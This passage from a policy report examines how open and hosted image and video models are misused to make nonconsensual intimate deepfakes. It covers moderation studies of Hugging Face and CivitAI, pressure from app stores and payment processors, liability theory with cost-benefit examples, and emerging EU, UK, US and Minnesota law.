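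Licences affect companies more than individuals, because companies have assets, customers and often legal departments. A European hospital or start-up will probably respect a regional exclusion, while a person who makes abusive videos has no particular reason to. HunyuanVideo came second to Wan in the forum study of AI-made sexual videos. Regional exclusions may not be meant to prevent abuse. MiniMax attributed its exclusions for H3 to litigation and unsettled rules, which suggests that the exclusions mostly protect the developer.

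### Privacy, research and power

Stricter controls on a hosted model require the operator to know more about its users. A service that checks identity documents, keeps every prompt and stores uploaded photographs holds an archive that could do a lot of damage if it leaked. Shevlane notes that an operator can monitor misuse in ways that preserve privacy, but leaves open how to do it well. Charging for access, as X did with Grok's image tools, also excludes honest users who can't pay.

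Access controls can also keep researchers out. Outsiders could count Grok's images because the Grok account posted them publicly. They could test the app and website with their own prompts, as Reuters did, but couldn't count what other people made there. Testers who look for abuse also have to send prompts that break the operator's rules, so the operator can suspend them.

Proposals for guaranteed access would take some of these decisions away from the operator. Shevlane suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. A researcher might upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results, so the weights would never leave the company. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard procedures for granting access, perhaps set by the National AI Research Resource, an American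 public programme that supplies researchers with computing power. It also warns that access could deepen inequalities between institutions. For image generators, a guarantee would need to include figures on misuse and protect good-faith testers from suspension, because access to the model alone provides neither.

Critics object that structured access leaves too much power with a few companies. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. Being able to run the same software doesn't help a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered. This is a good argument against treating open weights as democratic control, but it doesn't show that companies will use their power well, which xAI clearly failed to do with Grok.

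One remedy would be for a body independent of the developers to run a shared hosting service for many different models and decide who can use which of their abilities. This would also help university groups that can't afford their own servers and safety staff. Governments could instead let companies decide who gets access but set limits on those decisions, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children.

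## What can model-hosting platforms do?

A developer that has published its weights can no longer control who uses them, but most people still get the files from a few websites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of the extent to which these sites host deepfake generators, counts Hugging Face and CivitAI among the largest. Both save users a lot of work by storing very large files, letting people search them and view samples, and hosting instructions written by other users. Kamachee and colleagues note that such instructions let a CivitAI user produce custom explicit videos within minutes. People can also share files directly, for example through BitTorrent, but then they have to know which file they want and trust whoever supplies it.

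### Storing files and running models

A hosting site can store a general-purpose model, store an adapter built for abuse or to copy one person's appearance, or run a model on its own computers. The site knows much more about the resulting use in some of these cases than in others.

A platform that hosts a general-purpose model such as Wan can count downloads but can't see what people make with the model on their own computers. Deleting the model would also take it away from lawful users. The platform can still set conditions for listing a model, such as a published report on how it behaves after being retrained for harmful purposes. No developer of the ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues surveyed had published one.

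An adapter's name, description and sample images often make its purpose plain, so a moderator can judge it without seeing how people use it. Adapters that copy a real person's face are harder to judge. The person may have agreed, or the adapter may be for satire, and the file itself may contain nothing sexual. But users can combine it with a model that produces explicit images. A site that bans adapters of real people only when they are sexual will therefore miss many of the files that make such images possible. This is a reason to ban all adapters of real people who haven't consented.

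If the site runs the model, it has much the same powers as any company that hosts one, including the power to switch it off. But responsibility is less clear. According to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026), the platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company supplying the computing power may all be separate parties. Each can assume that one of the others has installed a filter.

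### The tests of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs models through Spaces, small applications that anyone can build and others can use in a web browser, often for free. In July 2026 the site had 1.5 million Spaces and more than 2.9 million models. Its rules forbid sexual content without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) investigated how well Spaces followed those rules. It was a three-part study for AI Forensics, the non-profit that also measured Grok's images.

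One study collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. It then used a language model to look for moderation in the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of these checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. This method can miss safeguards built into the image or video model itself, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

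In the second part, the researchers directly tested the nine models behind Hugging Face's highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven produced one. Nine models can't represent the whole site, but these were the ones users were most likely to come across.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73 per cent as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent, or about 53 requests, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved recognisable public figures. It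 is unclear how many of the other pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73 per cent as a lower bound for such Spaces, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. That claim seems too strong. To protect users' privacy they recorded no accounts or devices, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests, and someone who got an error message may have tried again in different words. People who want to remove a background may also prefer an established Space, while those who want nude images may try every new one. The experiment does show that people look for this service on Hugging Face, and that a Space with no filter will receive requests for abusive images soon after it opens.

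### What the company could check

According to a letter that US Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face on 30 July, the company acknowledged in its response a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The company also said, according to the letter, that filtering prompts or scanning output across the whole platform was not technically possible.

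A single filter for all of Hugging Face would be hard to build, because each Space is a separate program written by an outsider, and prompts don't all pass through one place in a common format. But the company doesn't need one. An outside group reviewed the code of nearly 500 Spaces with an openly available language model and tested nine models with one sentence. Hugging Face could run the same checks on every popular image-editing Space, repeat them when the code changes, and stop supplying computing power to Spaces that fail. It could also offer developers a standard filter that is on by default.

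Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August how many Spaces it had removed and how someone depicted in a fake could report the tool that made it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, took the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal material online.

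### CivitAI's ban on models of real people

CivitAI took a much stricter approach in May 2025, when it banned models designed to recreate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from card payment processors. The Take It Down Act also became US law that month. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when the person depicted reports them. The Act didn't oblige CivitAI to delete models, since this duty concerns images, but it made a business connected with such images riskier.

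Payment companies can act much faster than regulators, and they don't have to prove a breach of the law before ending a contract. Ofcom had made no findings about X nine months after it opened its investigation of Grok's images. A site that sells subscriptions or credits may be unable to pay for its servers if it loses card payments.

CivitAI users had saved copies of the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. At least one was explicitly for sexual content and depicted a teenage-looking version of an actress. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of some models, the company removed some of them but not all. Kamachee and colleagues describe a separate website that archives CivitAI's models to get around its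 moderation.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these models became harder to get overall. The figure of 5,000 shows that many survived, but not what share of the banned models they were. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) refers to tens of thousands of variants of open image models made to produce nonconsensual intimate images. If CivitAI banned a comparable number, the copies on Hugging Face were at most a quarter of them, though the archive site may hold many others. Answering the question properly would require download counts from all these sites before and after May 2025.

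The forum study by Cui, Wu and Zhang gives a little indirect evidence. At least eight months after the ban, 36 per cent of the fully generated celebrity images still came from SDXL, the older image model with many celebrity adapters. This suggests that people were still using the old adapters, perhaps from copies they had downloaded before the ban.

A ban on likeness adapters probably affects new adapters more than old ones. Someone who builds an adapter of a newly famous actor can no longer post it on the site with the largest audience. Archives of old adapters also become less useful as people move to newer models, because an adapter generally works only with the base model it was trained for. However, a ban does little to protect private individuals whose classmates have a picture of them, because image-to-video models that need only one photograph make a likeness adapter unnecessary.

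### Does removal work if copies remain?

Critics argue that removal is pointless because someone will always have a copy. *The malicious technical ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people with no technical skill make intimate images within minutes, so a site that deletes one leaves many others. Users can also move elsewhere. Reddit closed a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, and Ding and colleagues recount that many members moved to a dedicated website that later called itself the largest deepfake community.

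Removal can still prevent abuse by adding friction, meaning extra time, money or effort, if that makes some people give up. Many users followed the Reddit forum to its new site, but there is no count of those who didn't, and newcomers would no longer find it on Reddit, which millions of people visit every day.

Prices give an idea of how much easier it has become to get a deepfake. An article published by USENIX, a computing research association, reported that people who took commissions on one deepfake forum charged an average of $87.50 per video. The average price on 20 nudification websites was $0.64. The products may not be equivalent, but a teenager can spend $0.64 on impulse and would probably hesitate to pay a stranger $87.50 to make a video.

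The main numerical evidence is the piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite, in which removing search links raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The share of illegal downloads this prevented depends on how common piracy was. If there were *p* illegal downloads for each legal sale, and sales rose by 12 per cent because people bought what they would otherwise have copied, the share of illegal downloads that turned into sales was 0.12/*p*. That is 12 per cent if *p* is 1, but only 4 per cent if *p* is 3. But sales figures leave out people who gave up and bought nothing. Such people matter a great deal for intimate images, because a would-be abuser who gives up does no harm whether or not they find something else to do.

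The analogy with piracy is weaker in other ways. No lawful product can replace a sexual image of a particular classmate, so some abusers may search harder. The evidence also concerns search results, which makes it more relevant to Google than to Hugging Face. Each pirate needs a copy of the film, whereas an application can serve all its users with one copy of a model. Its operator can keep that copy for years after a hosting site deletes the original.

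Removing models should therefore work best against casual users who would find a tool through an ordinary search or a popular site. It should do much less against organised groups that keep archives, and almost nothing against the operator of an existing app. The overall benefit will probably be modest, and pressure on apps should be applied elsewhere.

### App stores, search engines and payments

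Ding and colleagues (2026) used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies for making, spreading and profiting from these images. They grouped eleven categories of technology by role. The last column of the table gives examples of what the companies involved could do.

| Role | Technologies | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and interfaces such as apps and websites | Filter data; refuse abusive requests |
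| Distribution | Channels on which people share the images | Remove reported images |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Close groups; remove links, adverts and apps |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms such as GitHub and CivitAI, and other critical service providers | Delete models and code; stop hosting an abusive service |
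| Monetisation | Payment processors | Stop handling payments |

The map helps explain why measures against a single tool often disappoint. The page for a popular face-swapping program on GitHub, a software-sharing site, sent users to the dedicated deepfake website for technical help. Shutting down either the program or the website's community would have left the other in place. Ding and colleagues don't estimate how much abuse each measure would prevent, and they recommend research on how an intervention against one technology affects the others.

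App operators depend on mainstream companies more than people who run a model at home do. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports that nudification services use mainstream platforms to reach customers and earn money, selling monthly subscriptions or virtual coins. An operator can restore a deleted model from a backup but can't easily replace its listing in Apple's App Store. Associations of US state attorneys general have written to search engines and payment processors about the problem. Losing card payments wouldn't close every service, since some also accept cryptocurrency, but having to buy it is another obstacle for casual customers.

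On 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply, the European Commission formally questioned Apple and Google about their app stores, Google about its search engine, and Meta about its services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. According to *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission wants to know whether the services have properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people reach these apps.

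The European Commission had asked about this before. Its *Commission scrutinises safeguards for minors* (2025) announced requests for information to Apple and Google on 10 October 2025, and SCL's *European Commission scrutinises child protection protocols under Digital Services Act* reports that the questions about their app stores covered tools for making sexualised content without consent. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. Nearly fourteen months later, the Commission was still asking how the stores kept such apps out.

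The December announcement names no model-hosting site. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers the argument that a ban on nudification apps won't reach the tools it targets, because they are on Hugging Face and don't need to be apps. This is a fair point about Spaces, which anyone can use in a browser. But someone who wants a fake nude and knows nothing about AI is more likely to search an app store than a site for machine-learning developers, so it makes sense to press both app stores and model-hosting sites.

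### Wrongful removals and private rules

Sites that search for abusive models automatically will also flag harmless ones. Suppose 5,000 of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models are abusive, and its software detects 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 33,700 models, of which about six out of seven would be harmless. Checking each for five minutes would take one employee about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half. Hugging Face, which 404 Media values at several billion dollars, can afford that. A site run by two volunteers would have fewer models to check but might have nobody free to check them, and banning every model of a human body could be easier.

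Reports from victims produce fewer false alarms than automatic searches, but they come after the harm. Sites could reduce repeated work by sharing digital fingerprints of the files they remove, much as Stop NCII coordinates takedowns of images. These fingerprints would identify a banned adapter re-uploaded unchanged to another site, but not one in which the uploader had altered a few numbers.

Companies may also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the models said the underlying software's terms forbade models for political purposes and Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too. Hugging Face was blocked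 in China at the time, so observers could easily suspect a commercial motive, whether or not there was one.

Payment companies are even less visible to the public. They answer to their shareholders and are bound by their contracts, and they may find it simpler to press a site to drop all adult material than to separate the lawful from the abusive. An artist whose work disappears as a result has no contract with the processor and usually no way to appeal to it.

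Deleting a model also takes it away from researchers who need examples to build detectors or study how to remove harmful abilities. A site could publish its reasons for each removal, offer an appeal, and keep lawful but risky models available to approved researchers. The site would still decide who counts as a researcher, which is awkward when the research is about the site itself, as with AI Forensics.

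## Who should pay when a released model is misused?

When payment companies pressed CivitAI to ban models of real people, the people depicted got no compensation. Liability law can require someone to compensate them. It is also meant to make whoever could most easily have prevented the harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent further harm.

Victims often can't find the person who made the fake, who is the obvious one to pay. More than half don't know who targeted them, according to testimony quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief defending the state's ban on "nudification" tools. Three women who testified to Minnesota legislators did know who had targeted them. A man they had trusted had made fakes of them and dozens of other women. One of the three missed two months of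 work, used up her savings and went into debt. If a court awarded 80 such victims $50,000 each, the man would owe $4 million, which few individuals could pay. Victims therefore have good reason to sue the companies that supplied the tool.

### Four kinds of liability

| Kind | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | What it means for a developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable loss | It pays if it skipped a precaution worth taking |
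| Strict liability | The defendant's activity caused the loss | It pays even if it took every reasonable precaution |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | It pays if the model counts as a product and is less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Criminal offence of supplying a tool | Usually, that the supplier made the tool for a forbidden purpose or knew of that purpose | It has more to fear if it publishes an adapter built for abuse than a general model |

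American courts often decide whether a product's design is defective by asking whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost, so a product liability claim can depend on much the same evidence as a negligence claim. Criminal penalties can deter suppliers even if no victim sues, but fines normally go to the state rather than the victim.

### When a stranger commits the abuse

A person who uses a developer's published weights to make an abusive image does so deliberately and often in breach of the licence. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate wrong. They make an exception when the first party should have guarded against that wrong. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, a British case from 1970, young offenders on a work trip escaped at night and damaged a yacht while the officers in charge of them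 were allegedly asleep. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because an escape by boat was an obvious risk.

The officers had control over the young offenders, but a developer has none over someone who downloads its model. Courts are more cautious about holding a supplier responsible for strangers, particularly when the product has many lawful uses. American copyright law makes a distinction that may be useful here. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by people who owned its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the Court held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable, because the company had promoted its software for infringement. The publisher of a general video model resembles Sony, while someone who advertises an adapter for digitally undressing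 people resembles Grokster.

Foreseeability should no longer be hard to prove for a new image-to-video model. The abuse of Wan is well documented, so a developer can't plausibly say in late 2026 that nobody expected this kind of misuse. Causation is harder to prove, because a victim has to show which model made the clip, perhaps with a commercial detector whose error rate the other side will question. She also has to show that the precaution the developer failed to take would have prevented the misuse.

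Weak safeguards complicate this last step. If an hour of retraining defeats a filter on the training data, a developer can argue that filtering would have made no difference to the victim. But the same fact also supports the claim that publishing a model nobody could make safe was careless. To accept that claim, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have released the weights at all, which judges may prefer to leave to legislators.

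### A worked example

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board to prevent an accident. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. If a precaution reduces the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, negligence law requires it on this approach when

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

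In an invented example, a developer is about to publish a video model, and there is a 30 per cent chance that people will use it for abuse that costs victims $20 million. Filtering the training data would cost $2 million and cut that chance to 15 per cent. The filter would prevent an expected loss of 0.15 × $20 million, or $3 million, so a careful developer would pay for it. If the filter cut the chance only to 22 per cent, the expected loss prevented would be only $1.6 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

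Suppose a hosting platform could spend $300,000 checking uploaded adapters and cut the chance from 30 to 18 per cent. Both measures together would cut it to 10 per cent.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Developer | $2.0m | $3.0m | $5.0m |
| Platform | $0.3m | $3.6m | $3.9m |
| Both | $2.3m | $2.0m | $4.3m |

The platform should now act and the developer should not, because once the platform checks adapters, the developer's $2 million filter would prevent only another $1.6 million of expected loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in the platform's position the "cheapest cost avoider". A company that modifies the model could also be in that position. Suppose nearly all the abuse came through one such company's app, and the company could cut the chance of harm to 5 per cent by spending $100,000 on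 checking its output. Only $1 million of expected loss would remain, so the developer's filter would cost more than the loss it could prevent.

This calculation assumes that each party knows what the others will do. In practice, each may leave the job to the others. The example also assumes that abusers have no other model to use. If half of the abusers stopped by the filter switched to another model, the filter would prevent only $1.5 million of loss and would no longer be required.

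Strict liability would instead change whether the developer publishes at all. Suppose again that only the developer can act. Under negligence law, it pays $2 million for the filter and owes nothing more. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $3 million to victims, for a total of $5 million. If the model earns it $4 million, it will publish under negligence law but not under strict liability, even if the model is worth another $50 million to hospitals, researchers and small companies that pay nothing for it.

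A company that charges for a hosted service collects more of the value it creates than a developer that releases its model openly, so strict liability is less likely to stop a hosted service that does more good than harm. This strongly supports applying strict liability to hosted image generators before open ones, although that approach would do nothing for the victims of open models.

### Europe's product rules

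The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which left the status of software unclear. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either too hard to prove.

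Some of its terms suit open models quite well. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, which could include a company that retrains a video model. The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control.

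The directive fits intimate images less well, because it covers only certain kinds of damage, such as death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. A woman whose doctor diagnoses depression after a fake circulates might have a claim, but a violation of privacy is not enough on its own. She would also have to persuade a court that a model is defective because strangers can use it to make fake nude images of her, and no court has yet had the chance to decide that under the new rules.

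The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Ai2, the non-profit that publishes Molmo 3 under a permissive licence, would probably qualify. MiniMax would not, because H3's licence restricts who may use it and the company sells access to the model. Wan is a harder case, because Alibaba gives away the weights under an open licence but also runs a cloud business that may gain from their popularity. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it, so victims of a commercial app can still sue the company that made the app.

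The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people prove negligence by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had influenced what an AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose only loss is privacy or reputation therefore depend on data-protection law and on national rules, which differ between countries. Breaking the AI Act's ban on nudification tools can lead to fines, but these don't compensate victims.

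### Britain: offences and copyright

Britain has made it a crime to supply some of these tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is police guidance on four new sections (66I to 66L) of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A "purported" intimate image is a fake that looks like a real one. The guidance is non-statutory, so it helps officers apply the offences but doesn't change what the offences cover.

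The bill that the government introduced in February 2025 created a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. It defined a generator as something that a person had made or adapted for creating such images. This covers an adapter trained for abuse, and the police can act against someone who has the file before they can prove what that person made with it. A general model that some users misuse doesn't fit the definition, because its developer made it for other purposes.

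The most important British case about published weights concerns copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, and the High Court ruled in November 2025. Getty couldn't win damages for the training without showing that it took place in Britain, so it argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. It is unlawful to import an infringing copy or deal in one commercially if you have reason to know that it is infringing.

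The court accepted part of this argument. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that an "article" can be intangible for this purpose, so it doesn't matter that weights are a file. But the model had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's pictures, so Sidley Austin's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* concludes that supplying it was lawful.

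Getty replies that an infringing copy doesn't have to contain a copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, citing "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* confirms, and there seems to be no ruling yet. If Getty wins, a developer that supplies such weights in Britain could be liable even if nobody misuses them. A commercial hosting platform might also be liable once it had reason to believe a model was an infringing copy.

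Getty did win a small part of its trade-mark claim, because older versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with Getty's watermark. According to Mondaq, the judge held Stability AI responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because the company controlled the training data. A deepfake victim might cite this to argue that a user's prompt does not always relieve the developer of responsibility. But the users did not intend to produce the watermark, whereas someone who uses a model to make a fake nude image of a classmate intends the harm.

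### American federal law

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a company against claims over content it helped create. How the law applies to generative AI is uncertain and depends on each party's role in the supply chain.

Hugging Face can argue that Section 230 protects it because an uploaded adapter is somebody else's information. xAI's argument is weaker because Grok generates the picture, even though a user asks for it. A developer whose model runs on a stranger's computer may not be providing an online service when the abuse happens, but it also didn't provide the image. Some claims avoid Section 230 by targeting a product's design. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged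 their sons to drive dangerously.

Courts may clarify some of this in cases about Grok. The Minnesota brief lists a class action by five children in California, two suits by families in Arkansas and one by a British member of parliament. According to the brief, SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. All of these cases concern a hosted service, whose operator could have blocked the requests and may have records of them. The developer of an open model can't block requests or record them when other people run the model on their own computers, which would make a lawsuit against that developer harder.

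Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including realistic fakes, without that person's consent. It gives victims no new right to sue for damages, and it does little about fakes that classmates pass around in private messages.

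### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota went further in May 2026 with House File 1606, which targets nudification tools themselves. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes this as a shift away from punishing only people who make or share the images. Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of such tools.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture. To nudify means to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would think it belonged to the identifiable individual depicted. That individual can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each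 unlawful access, download or use, and the money funds services for crime victims.

The word "download" suggests that the law could apply to a site that hosts a nudifying adapter. It is less clear whether a developer still "controls" a model that somebody runs at home. The Act also exempts tools that require the user's "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in shaping the result. This would cover ordinary photo-editing software. Installing an open video model takes some skill too, but afterwards the user may only have to upload a photo and type a sentence. A court could therefore decide that the exemption protects some open models and not others.

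xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The company's complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), says the law bans "humorous, scientific, artistic, satirical or innocuous images". The law does have two features that make it broad. It contains no exception for people who consent, and Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the breast and inner thigh. TechSpot reports xAI's objections that the law could cover shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear, and that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty every time.

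The state replies that it is regulating what a tool can do, and that xAI has no speech of its own at stake because users create the images. It adds that xAI can't speak for users who want to nudify people, since the company says it forbids this and has sued some of them. The state also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot. The xAI case may never reach the separate question of whether the weights are themselves protected speech.

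Both sides have to be careful how they describe Grok. Minnesota argues in its brief that the tool only facilitates what users create. That helps the state on free speech, but a company would say much the same to claim protection under Section 230. If xAI called the pictures its own expression, it would strengthen its free-speech case but weaken any claim that they are somebody else's content. The Minnesota law leaves Section 230 as it is, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech arguments in xAI's challenge.

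On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the lawsuit proceeds. He held that xAI's delay in suing suggested it did not face irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide the free-speech question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

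The Eighth Circuit appeals court suspended the law on 2 October while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it is hard to tell from it whether a narrower law, such as one with an exception for consent, would survive.

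### Proposals for dividing the cost

The founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each party answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, hosting sites for information about a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink-driving laws, which limit how much drivers may drink but in many American states can also make a bar liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

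The principle resembles the search for the cheapest cost avoider, and it would make an abusive app's operator pay most of the cost. It helps less when someone runs a model at home, because only the abuser has control by then. The developer's duties before release therefore matter a great deal. In the worked example, a platform responsible only for a file's origin and integrity would also have no duty to make the cheapest check.

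Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, propose a principle of equitable treatment for open-source developers and distributors. Open developers can't monitor every user or update every copy, as hosted services can, so a law requiring them to do so would stop anyone from lawfully publishing weights. Exempting them would let a company escape liability by publishing a model that it would have to control if it hosted it. The most sensible version of equal treatment is probably a common standard of reasonable care, under which a hosted service has to screen requests and an open developer has to do more testing before release.

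Under a safe harbour, a developer that meets a published standard is protected from some or all claims. This gives small developers certainty, whereas under negligence law they learn what counted as reasonable care only after a court has ruled. For an open video model, the standard might require filtered training data, a test of the model's safeguards against hostile retraining, and a default watermark. But there is little evidence that these measures protect people, and a standard based on documents alone would reward developers for paperwork. Legislators could instead have courts presume that a developer that meets the standard took reasonable care. A victim could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew its model was easy to abuse.

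Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims, and insurers could charge less for safer models. In the worked example, filtering would halve the expected loss, from $6 million to $3 million, so the premium should fall by about as much. But insurers need to estimate the risk, and nobody can count what people make with an open model. Nor can anyone cancel the copies already in use when claims start to rise. Some insurers are already wary of AI in general. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. For now, compulsory insurance seems practical for companies that sell image and video services but unrealistic for most people who publish weights.

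### Would volunteers and universities stop publishing?

Critics fear that liability would drive out the developers who gain least from publishing. A university group that gives away a speech model for a small language earns nothing from it, and a single lawsuit could cost more than the whole project, even if the group won. The large companies that remained would have less competition.

Something similar happened with medical implants. In the early 1990s, patients whose jaw implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants but hadn't made them. Large suppliers responded by restricting sales to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that the increased risk of lawsuits against suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but had no significant effect on innovation in the materials. Open-model developers resemble those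 suppliers because they earn little from any one use of their product and can't supervise how others use it. But a developer can't take back released weights the way DuPont could stop selling its material, so fear of liability would mostly affect future releases.

Negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, and a small research model that can't depict real people may need hardly any. But its developer would still have to pay to defend against a weak claim. Rules that let courts dismiss such claims early would reduce that cost, as would a safe harbour whose conditions a university could meet without hiring lawyers. Victims would lose little from either if they could still sue the company whose commercial app used the model.

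Legislators could also exempt people who publish without charge, much as the EU's product rules do for non-commercial open-source software, but the exemption should also depend on what they publish. Hobbyists who build adapters of real people often give them away, and a woman whose neighbour publishes an adapter of her face suffers just as much when it is free. For intimate images, it would therefore be a mistake to exempt free publishers from every kind of claim. The exemption should protect the university's speech model but not the neighbour's adapter.

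## How does EU law treat open multimodal models?

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but its ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent applies to everyone. The exemption therefore seems to protect a university's speech model but not an individual's undressing tool. However, the ban covers only "systems", and it is unclear whether a file of model weights or an adapter counts as one.

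Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 Act to add the ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the vote approving the amendment on 16 June. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

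### Models and systems

The Act defines an AI system as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. According to the original Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A video generator's weights are therefore a model, while a website where people upload a photograph and type a request is a system.

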